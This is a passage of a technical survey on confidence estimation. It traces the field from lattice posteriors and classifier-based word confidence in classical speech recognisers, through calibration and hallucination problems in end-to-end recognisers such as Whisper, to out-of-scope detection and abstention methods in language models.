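According to Fabian, Wessel and colleagues showed in 2001 that posteriors computed on lattices were the best confidence measures available, particularly when the calculation allowed for shifts in word boundaries. *Efficient Search Algorithms for Speech Recognition*, which summarises the work of their group at RWTH Aachen University, also reports that posteriors outperformed several measures that were not probabilities. The group then used its best measure to select speech for adapting a recogniser's sound models to a speaker. When the recogniser adapted using only high-confidence segments, its word error rate on German conversation fell from 22.6% to 21.5%.

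Kemp and Schaaf compared several confidence measures on the same words in *Estimating Confidence Using Word Lattices*. They used recordings of Germans arranging meetings, and trained a simple linear classifier to tag each of 5,940 recognised words as right or wrong. The recogniser got 85.3% of the words right, so tagging every word as right would have had the same accuracy.

| Signals given to the classifier | Accuracy of the tags | Reduction in tagging errors |
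|---|---|---|
| None (every word tagged as right) | 85.3% | |
| 11 signals from outside the lattice | 87.3% | 13.6% |
| Acoustic stability | 87.4% | 14.3% |
| Number of competing links | 87.5% | 14.9% |
| Lattice posterior | 88.0% | 18.3% |
| All lattice signals and acoustic stability | 88.9% | 24.5% |
| All signals | 90.0% | 29.9% |

Acoustic stability is how often the word appeared across about 100 transcripts produced with different balances between the acoustic and language model scores. The number of competing links works as a signal because the search prunes few hypotheses when many have similar scores. The 11 other signals included the word's length and the speaking rate.

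The posterior was the best single signal, but it removed less than a fifth of the tagging errors. Kemp and Schaaf computed it for individual links and did not sum it over the copies of each word, so a posterior can probably do better than this. Combining all the signals removed nearly a third of the errors. A neural network that also received the signals for the neighbouring words did slightly better, with an accuracy of 90.6%.

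### Classifiers that combine several signals

A confidence classifier learns from recognised words that someone has already marked as right or wrong. Gillick, Ito and Young, in *A Probabilistic Approach to Confidence Estimation and Evaluation*, used logistic regression, which gives each signal x a weight b and turns the total into a probability p that the word is right:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₅x₅

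Training chooses the constant a and the five weights that make the observed pattern of right and wrong words most probable. The first two signals are the word's duration and its language model score. The third is the difference between the word's average acoustic score and the best score that any state in the recogniser could get on the same frames. The fourth is the share of the 100 best sentences that contain the word in the same position. The fifth is the number of states still active in the search, which tends to be larger when many competing hypotheses have similar scores.

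The most informative signal was generally the share of the 100 best sentences that contained the word. Its weight was 2.7 on Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. With the other signals held constant, the odds of being right are therefore about four times as high for a word that appears in all 100 sentences as for one that appears in 50. This share resembles a posterior, except that every sentence counts equally.

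Gillick and colleagues scored the model by the average probability (a geometric mean) it gave to the correct outcome, which was whether each word was right or wrong. Their baseline gave every word the same confidence, equal to the overall share of words that were right. The model raised the average from 52.6% to 58.5% on Switchboard, from 68.8% to 76.6% on newspaper text read aloud, and by 5 to 6 points on Spanish and Mandarin phone calls. These gains are modest, since a perfect model would score 100%. However, confidence matched accuracy well when averaged over each speaker's words, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.89 across speakers within each collection. Average confidence was therefore a fairly reliable guide to which speakers the system had trouble with, even when it was uncertain about individual words.

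In *Neural-Network Based Measures of Confidence for Word Recognition*, Weintraub, Beaufays and colleagues gave 13 signals to a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained it on about 20,500 words from Switchboard and tested it on about 2,400, of which the recogniser had got just over half right. Accepting every word would be the wrong decision 48.9% of the time. Using the network with a 50% confidence threshold reduced this to 27.7%. The network was also fairly well calibrated, as its outputs were close to the observed share of correct words across most of the range from 0 to 1.

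To find out what each signal contributed, the researchers tested it alone and then trained the network without it:

| Signal | Error with this signal alone | Error with the other 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior from the N-best list | 31.4% | 29.6% |
| Best acoustic score | 34.7% | 27.9% |
| Number of phones in the word | 45.8% | 28.2% |
| Language model score | 46.2% | 28.2% |

The posterior was the most useful signal. Removing it added about 44 mistakes on the test words, whereas removing any other signal added about a dozen or fewer, which is too few to rank the others with much confidence. Several acoustic scores measured nearly the same thing, so removing any one of them did little harm. Word length is a poor guide on its own, but it adds information that the other signals don't contain.

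### Why other signals can improve on a posterior

If the recogniser's models were correct and its lattice complete, a classifier could not improve on the posterior by adding measurements such as duration and acoustic fit. The posterior would already be the probability of the word given the entire sound, and these measurements are computed from that same sound. The gains from adding them therefore come from flaws in the models and gaps in the lattice.

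For example, a lattice of known words can give a cough a high posterior as "yes". The acoustic signal that Gillick and colleagues used can expose the mistake, because it compares how well "yes" fits the audio with the best fit from any of the recogniser's sound models. This comparison is close to the likelihood-ratio test that verifiers apply with a garbage model.

A classifier can also learn from training data how reliable the posterior is. If words with a posterior of 95% are right only 85% of the time in that data, the classifier can lower its estimate to match. It can learn that short words with high posteriors are wrong more often than long ones, whereas a correction based only on the posterior could not account for word length.

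With unlimited training data, an extra signal can't make a sufficiently flexible classifier worse on average, because the classifier can ignore it. With only a few thousand words, the classifier may learn chance patterns instead. It also learns patterns specific to one recogniser and one kind of speech, so a new recogniser or a noisier telephone line may require new marked recordings. A lattice posterior needs much less data, because the scale is often the only number to set. Mangu and colleagues used the same rule for the scale on broadcast news as on telephone conversations, without retuning it.

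### Confidence in a word and confidence in its meaning

If a caller says "November seventh" and a travel system outputs "November seven", the system has made a word error but will still book the right date. A classifier trained on word errors would learn to give "seven" a low confidence, and the system might reject a correct booking.

Posteriors have a similar problem. Suppose the lattice gives "November seventh" 45%, "November seven" 40% and "November eleventh" 15%. A system with a 50% threshold would reject the date, because no version of the last word reaches it. But the first two versions mean the same thing. If the system converts each path into a date before adding up the probabilities, 7 November gets 85%. This is the same sum used for copies of a word with different start times.

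Word confidence can also be high when the recogniser has missed a word. If a driver says "don't call Anna" and the recogniser outputs "call Anna", both output words are right and may deserve high confidence, but the missing word has no score of its own. Gillick and colleagues explicitly left missing words out of their model. A confusion network can reveal the problem if it keeps "don't" as an alternative to the empty entry in the first slot. Adding up the path probabilities for each meaning would then divide the total between calling Anna and not calling her.

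The designer of a travel system knows the possible meanings in advance, such as a date, a city or a fare, so the system can add up probabilities by meaning. It can also have a separate confidence for each meaning and ignore a doubtful "um" or "please". Free text has no such list of meanings. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, applied word posteriors to translations and had to compare several definitions of the posterior. Two translations of a sentence have no common timeline, so it isn't obvious when a word in one is the same word as in the other. With language models, the problem extends to whole answers, because researchers who sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning need a way to judge that "7 November" and "a week after Halloween" are the same answer.

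## What changed when recognisers became end-to-end neural networks?

The confidence methods described so far rely on parts that newer recognisers lack. An end-to-end recogniser is a single neural network that maps audio to text, without separate sound models, a pronunciation dictionary or an n-gram model. In one common design, an encoder turns the audio into lists of numbers, and a decoder produces the text one token at a time, basing each token on the encoder's output and the tokens already produced. A language model generates text in the same way, with a prompt in place of the audio, so the change in recognisers is the closest natural test of how well the older methods transfer to language models.

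### An open vocabulary without a lattice

The recogniser's tokens are usually pieces of words, so it can write words that no one put on a list. In Jupiter, the telephone weather service, a word outside the vocabulary was always an error. *Fast Entropy-Based Methods of Word-Level Confidence Estimation* (Laptev and Ginsburg, 2022) used a recogniser with only 128 tokens. On clearly read audiobooks, it got 1.1% of words with one or two tokens wrong, and 5.5% of words with more than six. Words with many tokens tend to be rare, because common words and word pieces get tokens of their own. The recogniser still got most of them right, although many had probably occurred in its training data.

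In exchange, designers lost the explicit signal that a word was unknown. Jupiter's loop of phones could mark "Franklin" as unknown. An end-to-end recogniser might write "Franklin", "Franklyn" or "Frankfurt", and the text doesn't show whether the word is familiar or a guess at a new name. If the recogniser gets an unknown word wrong, the error is now an ordinary misrecognition, which the system can catch only if its confidence is low.

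Confidence also became harder to compute. A lattice is compact because an n-gram model uses only the previous one or two words, so paths that share their most recent words can share their continuation. An end-to-end decoder uses all the preceding text, so paths can't merge. For the earlier example of a ten-word sentence with two possibilities for each word, the decoder would need a tree with 2,046 links instead of a lattice with 20. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Estimation for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Speech Recognition*, say that computing word posteriors this way takes a prohibitive amount of computation.

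The obvious substitute is the decoder's own probability for each token. At every step the network gives each token a score s, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(token) = exp(s of that token) / sum of exp(s) over all tokens

### Probabilities that run too high

Li and colleagues compared a classical recogniser with an end-to-end one, both trained on 100 hours of audiobooks and with word error rates of 7% to 8%. They kept only the utterances whose confidence exceeded a threshold and measured the error rate among them. As the threshold rose, the classical recogniser's error rate fell steadily, but the end-to-end recogniser's rose sharply near the top of the scale because some of its most confident transcripts were badly wrong. Laptev and Ginsburg call a recogniser overconfident if the median probability of its wrong outputs is above 90%, and report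 that this is typical of overtrained models. With such a model, a 90% threshold would accept more than half of the errors.

One likely cause is that the decoder always receives the correct preceding tokens during training but receives its own output in use. After a mistake, it has to continue a text unlike those it was trained to continue, and its probabilities may no longer match its accuracy.

Techniques that improve the transcript can also distort the probabilities. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give some probability (20% in this case) to tokens other than the correct one. When Li and colleagues removed it, the word error rate on clear speech rose from 7.5% to 10.6%. Normalised cross entropy is 1 for perfect confidence scores and 0 for scores no better than the overall accuracy. Without smoothing, it rose from −0.195 to 0.106 on clear speech but fell from 0.131 to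 −0.131 on harder speech. Smoothing therefore probably caused part of the poor result on clear speech by making the probabilities of correct tokens too low.

Beam search can also make probabilities too low. It keeps several partial transcripts and compares their total scores, so the winning transcript may contain a token that ranked second at its step. Such a token can't have a probability above 50%, even if it is almost certainly right in the context of the whole sentence. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, found that word confidence on clear audiobooks was off by 1.7 percentage points on average, but by 17.9 points in the worst confidence range.

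Shi, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate and Reliable Confidence Estimation Based on Non-Autoregressive End-to-End Speech Recognition System*, dispute that overconfidence causes the jump in errors at high thresholds. They found jumps only among utterances in which the recogniser had missed a word. As in classical recognisers, a missing word has no score of its own, so it can't lower the transcript's confidence. However, Li and colleagues also found high softmax probabilities on wrong tokens when they scored tokens individually, a test that excludes missing words. Overconfidence and missing words therefore both seem to be real problems.

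### Training a separate confidence module

Li and colleagues left the recogniser unchanged and trained a small network to estimate whether each token was right. Its inputs are the decoder's internal state, a summary of the audio the decoder is using at that step, and the numbers that represent the chosen token. These pass through one layer of 256 units, and the output is a confidence between 0 and 1. The network adds 0.4% to the recogniser's size.

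To train the module, the researchers generated the eight best transcripts for each recording and aligned them with the correct text. Matching tokens were labelled 1, and substituted or inserted ones 0. A recogniser makes few mistakes on its own training data, so they masked large parts of the audio to produce more errors. Like the classifiers of the 1990s, the module learns from outputs marked as right or wrong, but its signals come from inside the network instead of from a list chosen by an engineer.

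The table shows normalised cross entropy for words. In the corrected rows, the researchers also adjusted the scores on separate recordings to match observed accuracy, without changing their ranking.

| Confidence score | Clear speech | Harder speech |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, uncorrected | −0.180 | 0.139 |
| Module, uncorrected | 0.192 | 0.039 |
| Softmax, corrected | 0.269 | 0.195 |
| Module, corrected | 0.350 | 0.270 |
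| Softmax, corrected, with a language model | 0.103 | 0.109 |
| Module, corrected, with a language model | 0.337 | 0.263 |

The module did better than softmax in every comparison except uncorrected scores on harder speech. The last two rows come from a recogniser that also used an external language model to help choose the words. Adding the language model cut the word error rate from 7.5% to 6.8% on clear speech and from 21.6% to 19.8% on harder speech, but it made the softmax confidence scores much worse. The module's scores got only slightly worse; it received the language model's probability as an extra input.

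The module still can't score a missing word. Shi and colleagues used a recogniser that first estimates from the audio how many tokens there should be, then gave each expected token a confidence. In one Chinese example, the transcript had one wrong character and one missing character out of nine, an accuracy of 78%. A module like Li's gave an average confidence of 86%. Their module gave the missing character a confidence of 5%, which lowered the average to 77%.

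### Turning token scores into word scores

Users usually want a confidence for each word, but the decoder gives one for each token. Suppose a recogniser writes "Franklin" as three tokens with probabilities of 98%, 95% and 40%. The average is 78%, the minimum is 40% and the product is 37%. With a threshold of 50%, the system would accept the word if it used the average and reject it if it used the minimum or the product.

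*An Evaluation of Word-Level Confidence Estimation for End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (Oneață, Caranica and colleagues, 2021) compared these choices on four sets of recordings. It used log probabilities, so its sum corresponds to the product in the example. The sum and the minimum were both significantly better than the average. An average hides a single doubtful token. It also discards the number of tokens, which helps predict errors because longer words were more often wrong.

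They also tested entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over all possible tokens:

H = −sum of p · log p over all tokens

When the top token has 60% of the probability, the entropy is 0.67 if one rival has the other 40%, but 3.07 if 400 rivals have 0.1% each. Entropy alone did worse than the top token's log probability, but temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant before the softmax, reversed the order. The table shows discrimination on TED talks, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

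| Score, summed over a word's tokens | No scaling | Temperature | Temperature and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the top token | 0.800 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| Negative entropy | 0.776 | 0.835 | 0.855 |

For the last column, Oneață and colleagues ran the network 64 times with random parts switched off and averaged the probabilities. Temperature scaling with entropy gets most of the benefit with a fraction of the computation, which makes it a strong baseline. But it needs transcribed speech to fit the temperature, and they used other TED talks for this.

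Laptev and Ginsburg looked for a score that needed no training. They used a form of entropy that raises each probability to a power, and got the best results with a power of 1/3. This turns 0.001 into 0.1 but 0.9 into only 0.97, so unlikely alternatives have more influence. They scored each word by its lowest-scoring token. For one type of recogniser, this raised discrimination from 0.822 to 0.846 on clear speech and from 0.847 to 0.880 on harder speech, compared with multiplying the top probabilities.

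The new score's advantage over the product of top probabilities almost disappeared on recordings of pure noise, where every output word was invented. With the threshold set to reject 5% of correct words on ordinary speech, the new score caught 37.7% of the invented words and the product caught 36.8%.

### Confidence on unfamiliar audio

A confidence score is most useful when the audio differs from the training data, since that is when a recogniser makes the most mistakes. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on TED talks and telephone conversations. Its word error rate was 2.7% on clear audiobooks, 9.4% on the talks and 28.3% on the telephone calls. They trained one module to score words and another to score whole utterances.

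They then gave the modules information about the new kind of speech without using human transcripts. The recogniser transcribed the new recordings, and the researchers treated its output as correct. They distorted the same recordings, had the recogniser transcribe them again, and trained the modules to spot where the second transcript differed from the first. The modules also received probabilities from a language model trained on text from the new domain.

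| Measure | Softmax | Module | Module with new-domain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks: equal error rate for words | 24.1% | 18.3% | 16.1% |
| Calls: equal error rate for words | 20.2% | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| Talks: errors in the 200 most confident utterances | 48.5% | 25.5% | 18.5% |
| Calls: errors in the 200 most confident utterances | 57.5% | 23.0% | 17.0% |

The last two rows give the share of utterances with at least one mistake. More than half of the telephone utterances ranked highest by softmax score contained a mistake. The modules helped a lot even on unfamiliar audio, and the extra data helped further. On the talks, most of the word-level improvement came from the recogniser's own transcripts. The method depends on those transcripts being reasonably good, so it may fail where the recogniser is weakest.

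Jia and Van hamme show that calibration can get much worse under a larger change. They trained a recogniser on audiobooks and tested it on Common Voice, a collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud, where its word error rate was 45.8%. The average gap between softmax confidence and accuracy grew from 1.7 to 23.8 percentage points. For their own module, which uses only the scores and ranks from the beam search, the gap grew from 0.4 to 18.6 points. After they retrained the module on 20,000 transcribed Common Voice utterances, without changing the recogniser, its gap fell to 2.3 points and its discrimination improved from 0.778 to 0.891. The recogniser's scores therefore still contained useful information about its errors, but the relationship the module had learned on audiobooks no longer held.

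### Text from silence and noise

An end-to-end recogniser can turn a cough into a whole sentence, whereas a classical one could turn it into a word such as "yes". The end-to-end recogniser's decoder has learned what transcripts usually look like, so it can produce likely text, which researchers call a hallucination, even when the audio contains no speech.

The best-known examples come from Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 after training it on about 680,000 hours of audio. Whisper can explicitly reject a stretch of audio by using a token that stands for "no speech". *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) reports that this token's probability was not reliable enough alone, so Whisper combines a threshold of 0.6 on that probability with a threshold of −1 on the average log probability of the written tokens, which corresponds to a typical token probability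 of 37%. To catch repeated phrases, Whisper also checks whether the text compresses by a factor of more than 2.4, and if it does, Whisper tries again with more randomness.

Adding the silence check cut the average word error rate on seven sets of long recordings from 10.6% to 10.2%. The developers describe these rules as a workaround. If the decoder gives a stock phrase a high probability, the phrase can pass the second threshold no matter how likely "no speech" is.

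In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured the problem on 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. In spring 2023, Whisper added invented phrases or sentences to its transcripts of 187 recordings (1.4%). For a speaker who said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", it added instructions about softened butter and a mixing bowl. The researchers judged 38% of the inventions harmful, for example because they described violence or a made-up medical condition.

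The researchers looked for invented text by running Whisper twice on the same audio and flagging passages that changed, since real speech usually produced the same words both times. This method misses any invented text that is identical in both runs, so the true rate may have been higher.

Later tests used audio with no speech. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 such recordings, and it output words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs, probably because Whisper was trained on video subtitles. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that the same model output words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of room tone and 89.9% of 1,168 other non-speech sounds. Barański and colleagues kept more of Whisper's default settings,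 which may explain part of the difference.

The most effective remedy in the 2025 study was a separate speech detector that removed non-speech audio before Whisper received it. On speech with added noise, this cut the share of transcripts with detected hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%, and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%. (The error rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) Whisper's own setting for skipping long silences only reduced the share of transcripts with hallucinations to 14.6%. The detector does part of a garbage model's job by modelling speech and rejecting everything else, but it can't stop the decoder from inventing words during real speech.

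Retraining Whisper to write nothing for noise also works, but it can suppress real speech. Zolkepli tested a Malay version of Whisper whose training had included non-speech audio. It wrote words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for its base model. However, when synthetic voices spoke phrases such as "thank you for watching", it recovered 41.1% of them, compared with 68.0% for the base model. Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on noise paired with empty transcripts and on synthetic recordings of the stock phrases paired with correct transcripts. The best version wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone recordings, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. Its word error rate on clear English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

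*AURA* (2026) shows that more training can reduce hallucinations further but also add errors on clear speech. Its method edits activations inside Whisper. After five passes through the training data, the hallucination rate on city noises had fallen from 89.2% to 4.4%, while the word error rate on clear speech had risen from 1.9% to 2.1%. After 25 passes, the hallucination rate was 0.9%, but the word error rate was 4.4%.

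Hallucinations during real speech are harder to detect. For *HALAS* (2026), Barański, Jasiński and colleagues had people check the output of seven recognisers, including newer models from Nvidia, on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. Each recogniser hallucinated on between 21.4% and 43.8% of the clips. These rates are far higher than in normal use because the researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed most.

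The best detector for Whisper large-v3 was a simple classifier that used the decoder's internal state after the last token. It caught 58.5% of hallucinated transcripts, and 53.9% of the transcripts it flagged were hallucinated. It did better than two general-purpose language models that compared the output with the correct transcript. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports 83.6% accuracy for a similar classifier, but on the easier task of separating a recogniser's good transcripts from its very bad ones.

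Many recent recognisers attach an audio encoder to a full language model, and they also produce text for noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25.2% of noise recordings and another recent system for 29.3%. A model trained to account for uncertainty in the audio did so for 4.5%. The problem is rare on ordinary speech, where *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates between 0.01% and 0.35% for a version of Qwen3-ASR, depending on the type of recording.

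The way a test set is prepared can therefore hide the problem. Zolkepli searched two collections drawn largely from online video for clips on which Whisper looped or wrote words when there was no speech. Such clips made up 0.4% of the collection that had been cut to contain speech and 54.7% of the uncut one.

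## Can a language model have a garbage model?

In speech recognition, a garbage model covers everything outside a list of words. A language model's tokens can spell any string, including a newly invented name, so no input is outside its vocabulary in that sense. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, use the example "When did George Orwell write 'The Invisible Man'?" The words and the pattern are familiar, and the same question about *Animal Farm* would be easy, but this one has no answer because H. G. Wells wrote *The Invisible Man*.

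A language model can therefore lack a fact even when every word in the question is familiar. It can also have all the relevant facts and still be unable to answer, because the question leaves out a detail or has no single right answer.

### Questions that call for abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, sorted these questions into six kinds:

| Kind | Problem | Example |
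|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | How many planets have life? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did Orwell write *The Invisible Man*? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who won the latest election? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Which city is the most beautiful? |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a necessary detail | What dose should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if nobody gives its weight? |
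| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | When did the war end? |

The benchmark combines 20 datasets and has more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, plus answerable questions to test for needless abstention. The researchers made three of the maths and science datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention, and was 88% accurate on a human-labelled sample. The definition of abstention was broad enough to include answers with caveats, so the scores are more generous than a count of plain "I don't know" responses.

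The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Some abstained almost every time on a dataset of unknowable questions, but some almost never did on medical cases with missing details. Size made little difference. Llama models with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) abstained about as often on average as those with 8 billion. Two models with further training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often than the models they came from, even on maths. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A prompt that described when to abstain raised the scores of models with and without this training.

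Each kind of question needs a different check. A model has to know who wrote the book to catch the false premise about Orwell, and it has to plan the calculation to notice that the dog's weight is missing. These questions are worded almost the same way as answerable ones, so a single model of "unanswerable text" would have little to distinguish them by.

### Assistants with a fixed list of intents

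Assistants that perform a fixed set of actions, such as transferring money or sending a text, are a closer match to the speech case. Developers call each action an intent, and a request that matches none of them is out of scope. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, a dataset of 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests such as "how are my sports teams doing".

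They tried three methods, each with a counterpart in speech recognition. The first adds a 151st class and trains it on out-of-scope examples, as AT&T trained its garbage model on stray speech. The second rejects a request if the classifier's probability is below a threshold. The third puts a separate filter in front of the classifier. The table shows results for BERT, an early language model that the researchers trained further for this task.

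| Method | Accuracy on the 150 intents | Out-of-scope requests detected |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold on probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Filter, 250 examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Filter, 250 examples and Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

BERT hardly ever confused the intents but missed at least 40% of out-of-scope requests. The best system, a commercial-style toolkit with an extra class and 250 examples, caught 66% of them. More examples of the right kind helped a lot. Adding 14,750 sentences from Wikipedia did not help BERT, even though that version of the filter also had far more in-scope requests to learn from. Encyclopedia sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so the filter probably learned little from them about where the boundary lies. Good examples are hard to get, because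 when the researchers asked people to write out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results were out of scope.

Later methods often start from the list of intents instead. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) uses no labelled out-of-scope examples in training and keeps all 1,200 for the test. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) still uses CLINC150, along with sets of banking and programming questions. Some researchers who grouped the requests with language models excluded the out-of-scope ones from their tests. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps them and treats "none" as the correct answer.

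### Tokens that stand for "I don't know"

A developer can give a general language model a similar competitor by adding an "I don't know" token to its vocabulary. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, did this with Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further on a billion tokens of ordinary text. Training normally gives the whole target probability to the token that comes next in the text. Whenever the model ranked a different token highest, Cohen and colleagues moved a share λ of the target to the new token:

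λ = ½ × (1 − p(correct token) / p(top token))

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and after "of" the model gives "Germany" 60% and "France" 15%. Then λ is ½ × (1 − 15/60) = 37.5%, so the target becomes 62.5% for "France" and 37.5% for "I don't know". If "France" already ranks highest, λ is zero, and training penalises any probability on the new token. The method needs no labels because the text shows whether the model's guess was right.

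The factor of ½ prevents "I don't know" from becoming a better prediction than the correct token. Without this cap and the penalty, the model learned to put most of its probability on "I don't know" every time. Similarly, a recogniser's loop of phones has to be restrained because it can match any word.

The table gives results per 100 questions from two sets of factual questions, which Cohen and colleagues rephrased as sentences to complete. The model abstained on the rest. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the precision and recall that the researchers report.

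| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | PopQA: right | PopQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 52.0 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 64.5 |
| Threshold on the first token's probability | 41.1 | 17.3 | 20.6 | 11.3 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 52.5 | 24.1 | 20.4 | 9.3 |
| "I don't know" token | 52.0 | 19.7 | 20.5 | 5.7 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed more than half of the wrong answers without reducing the number of right ones. On PopQA, it removed about nine in ten wrong answers, but also 42% of the right ones. A simple probability threshold lost as many right answers on PopQA and let through twice as many wrong ones. Sampling several answers and abstaining unless more than half meant the same thing came closer to the token's performance, but takes several times the computation.

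The token is harder to use in longer text. Even a model that knows the facts often can't predict the next word, because a sentence can continue in many ways. Cohen and colleagues expected the token to come up often in long outputs, so they ignored it when they tested the model on summaries.

### Adjusting the balance at run time

Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to start each response with a token that marks it as an answer or a refusal. The developer chooses a threshold T at run time, and the model begins with the refusal token if that token's probability exceeds T. In the Orwell example, the model corrects the false premise when T is low and replies that Orwell wrote the book in 1952 when T is high.

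This threshold works like the garbage model's entry penalty. If only the two tokens are possible, a threshold of 10% has the same effect as adding log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to the refusal token's score and choosing the token with the higher score. The developer can also add a fixed amount, called a logit bias, directly to the score. A bias of 4 multiplies the token's odds by about 55.

The training data mix abstentions with refusals of harmful requests, so changing a single threshold changes how often the model does either. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one of them for safety. In the table, indeterminate questions have no definite answer, and incomplete ones lack information. The last column shows how often the model declined answerable questions that resembled ones it should decline.

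| Version | Indeterminate declined | Incomplete declined | Answerable declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, normal sampling | 85.8% | 90.7% | 13.3% |
| One token, 10% threshold | 88.5% | 95.0% | 22.8% |
| Five tokens, normal sampling | 85.6% | 88.8% | 11.6% |
| Five tokens, 10% threshold for two | 93.6% | 90.1% | 11.9% |

Lowering the threshold for the single token made the model decline far more answerable questions. With five tokens, the researchers could lower the threshold for only the two weakest categories, one of which was indeterminate questions. This caught more of those questions while making the model decline almost no additional answerable ones. The gain may be somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test questions.

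A garbage path fully determines a recogniser's output, but a language model goes on to write text after a refusal or answer token, and that text may not match it. The model declined in 46 of 323 cases after an answer token. It answered in 29 of 1,048 cases after a refusal token, often by stating that it has no opinions and then summarising what most people think.

The training examples also affect how broadly the model generalises refusal. When the only examples added were refusals of questions about events outside the model's training period, the model began to decline about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this.

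### The base model as a garbage model

A speech verifier compares a word's score with the score of an alternative model. Many developers of language models already have the two models they need for such a comparison, because they take a general base model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on one domain such as law. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a text x:

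S(x) = p(x | base model) / p(x | fine-tuned model)

A high ratio means the text is more typical of language in general than of the domain. The base model acts as the garbage model, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma justifies the ratio here too, if each model correctly describes its kind of text.

The fine-tuned model's probability is a poor guide on its own. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so short texts tend to score higher whatever their topic. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on newsgroup posts and tried to detect sentences from film reviews, which are much shorter. Discrimination was 0.008 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because the model gave nearly every review sentence a higher probability than the newsgroup posts. With the ratio, discrimination was perfect to three decimal places.

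The ratio did less well on CLINC150, where out-of-scope requests resemble in-scope ones. Its discrimination was 0.917, compared with 0.821 for the fine-tuned model's probability alone. A 2021 method by Podolskiy and colleagues reached 0.982 on the same test. That method benefits from a closed list of intents, because it measures how far a request lies from the known intents and can use the labels of all 150, which the ratio does not use.

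The alternative model must also fit the inputs it is meant to represent. In one collection of text messages, spammers had misspelled words to get past filters, so the base model fit the spam poorly. The ratio's discrimination was 0.866, compared with 0.960 for the fine-tuned model alone. When Zhang and colleagues trained the alternative model on spam as well, the ratio reached 1.000.

For a question-answering system, the goal is to detect questions outside the model's field. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on maths problems answered "Are there nuclear power plants in the US?" with a calculation that ended in "The answer is: 30". Zhang and colleagues computed the ratio for the question, for the model's answer, and for the answer given the question. The table shows how well each version separated general yes-or-no questions from questions in the model's field.

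| Text compared | Maths model | Law model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Answer | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Answer given the question | 0.75 | 0.13 |

The version that worked best for the maths model worked worst for the law model. Only the ratio for the answer beat chance with both models, so a developer would need examples from outside the field to choose a version with confidence.

Even a perfect ratio would detect unfamiliar topics rather than missing knowledge, because a question about an obscure chemist's birthplace looks much like one about a famous chemist's. A general assistant also has no single domain to compare with the rest of language.

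### Abstention inside the network

A language model may already contain something like a garbage model without anyone adding a token. In 2025 Anthropic described a default pathway in its Claude 3.5 Haiku model that leads to "I can't answer". When the model recognises a name, features that represent known people and things suppress this pathway. Anthropic suggested that the model often invents facts when this suppression happens by mistake, for example when a name is familiar but the model lacks the relevant facts.

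Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. An earlier version of the paper reports that artificially changing these features could make a model decline questions about people it knew about, or invent details about people it didn't.

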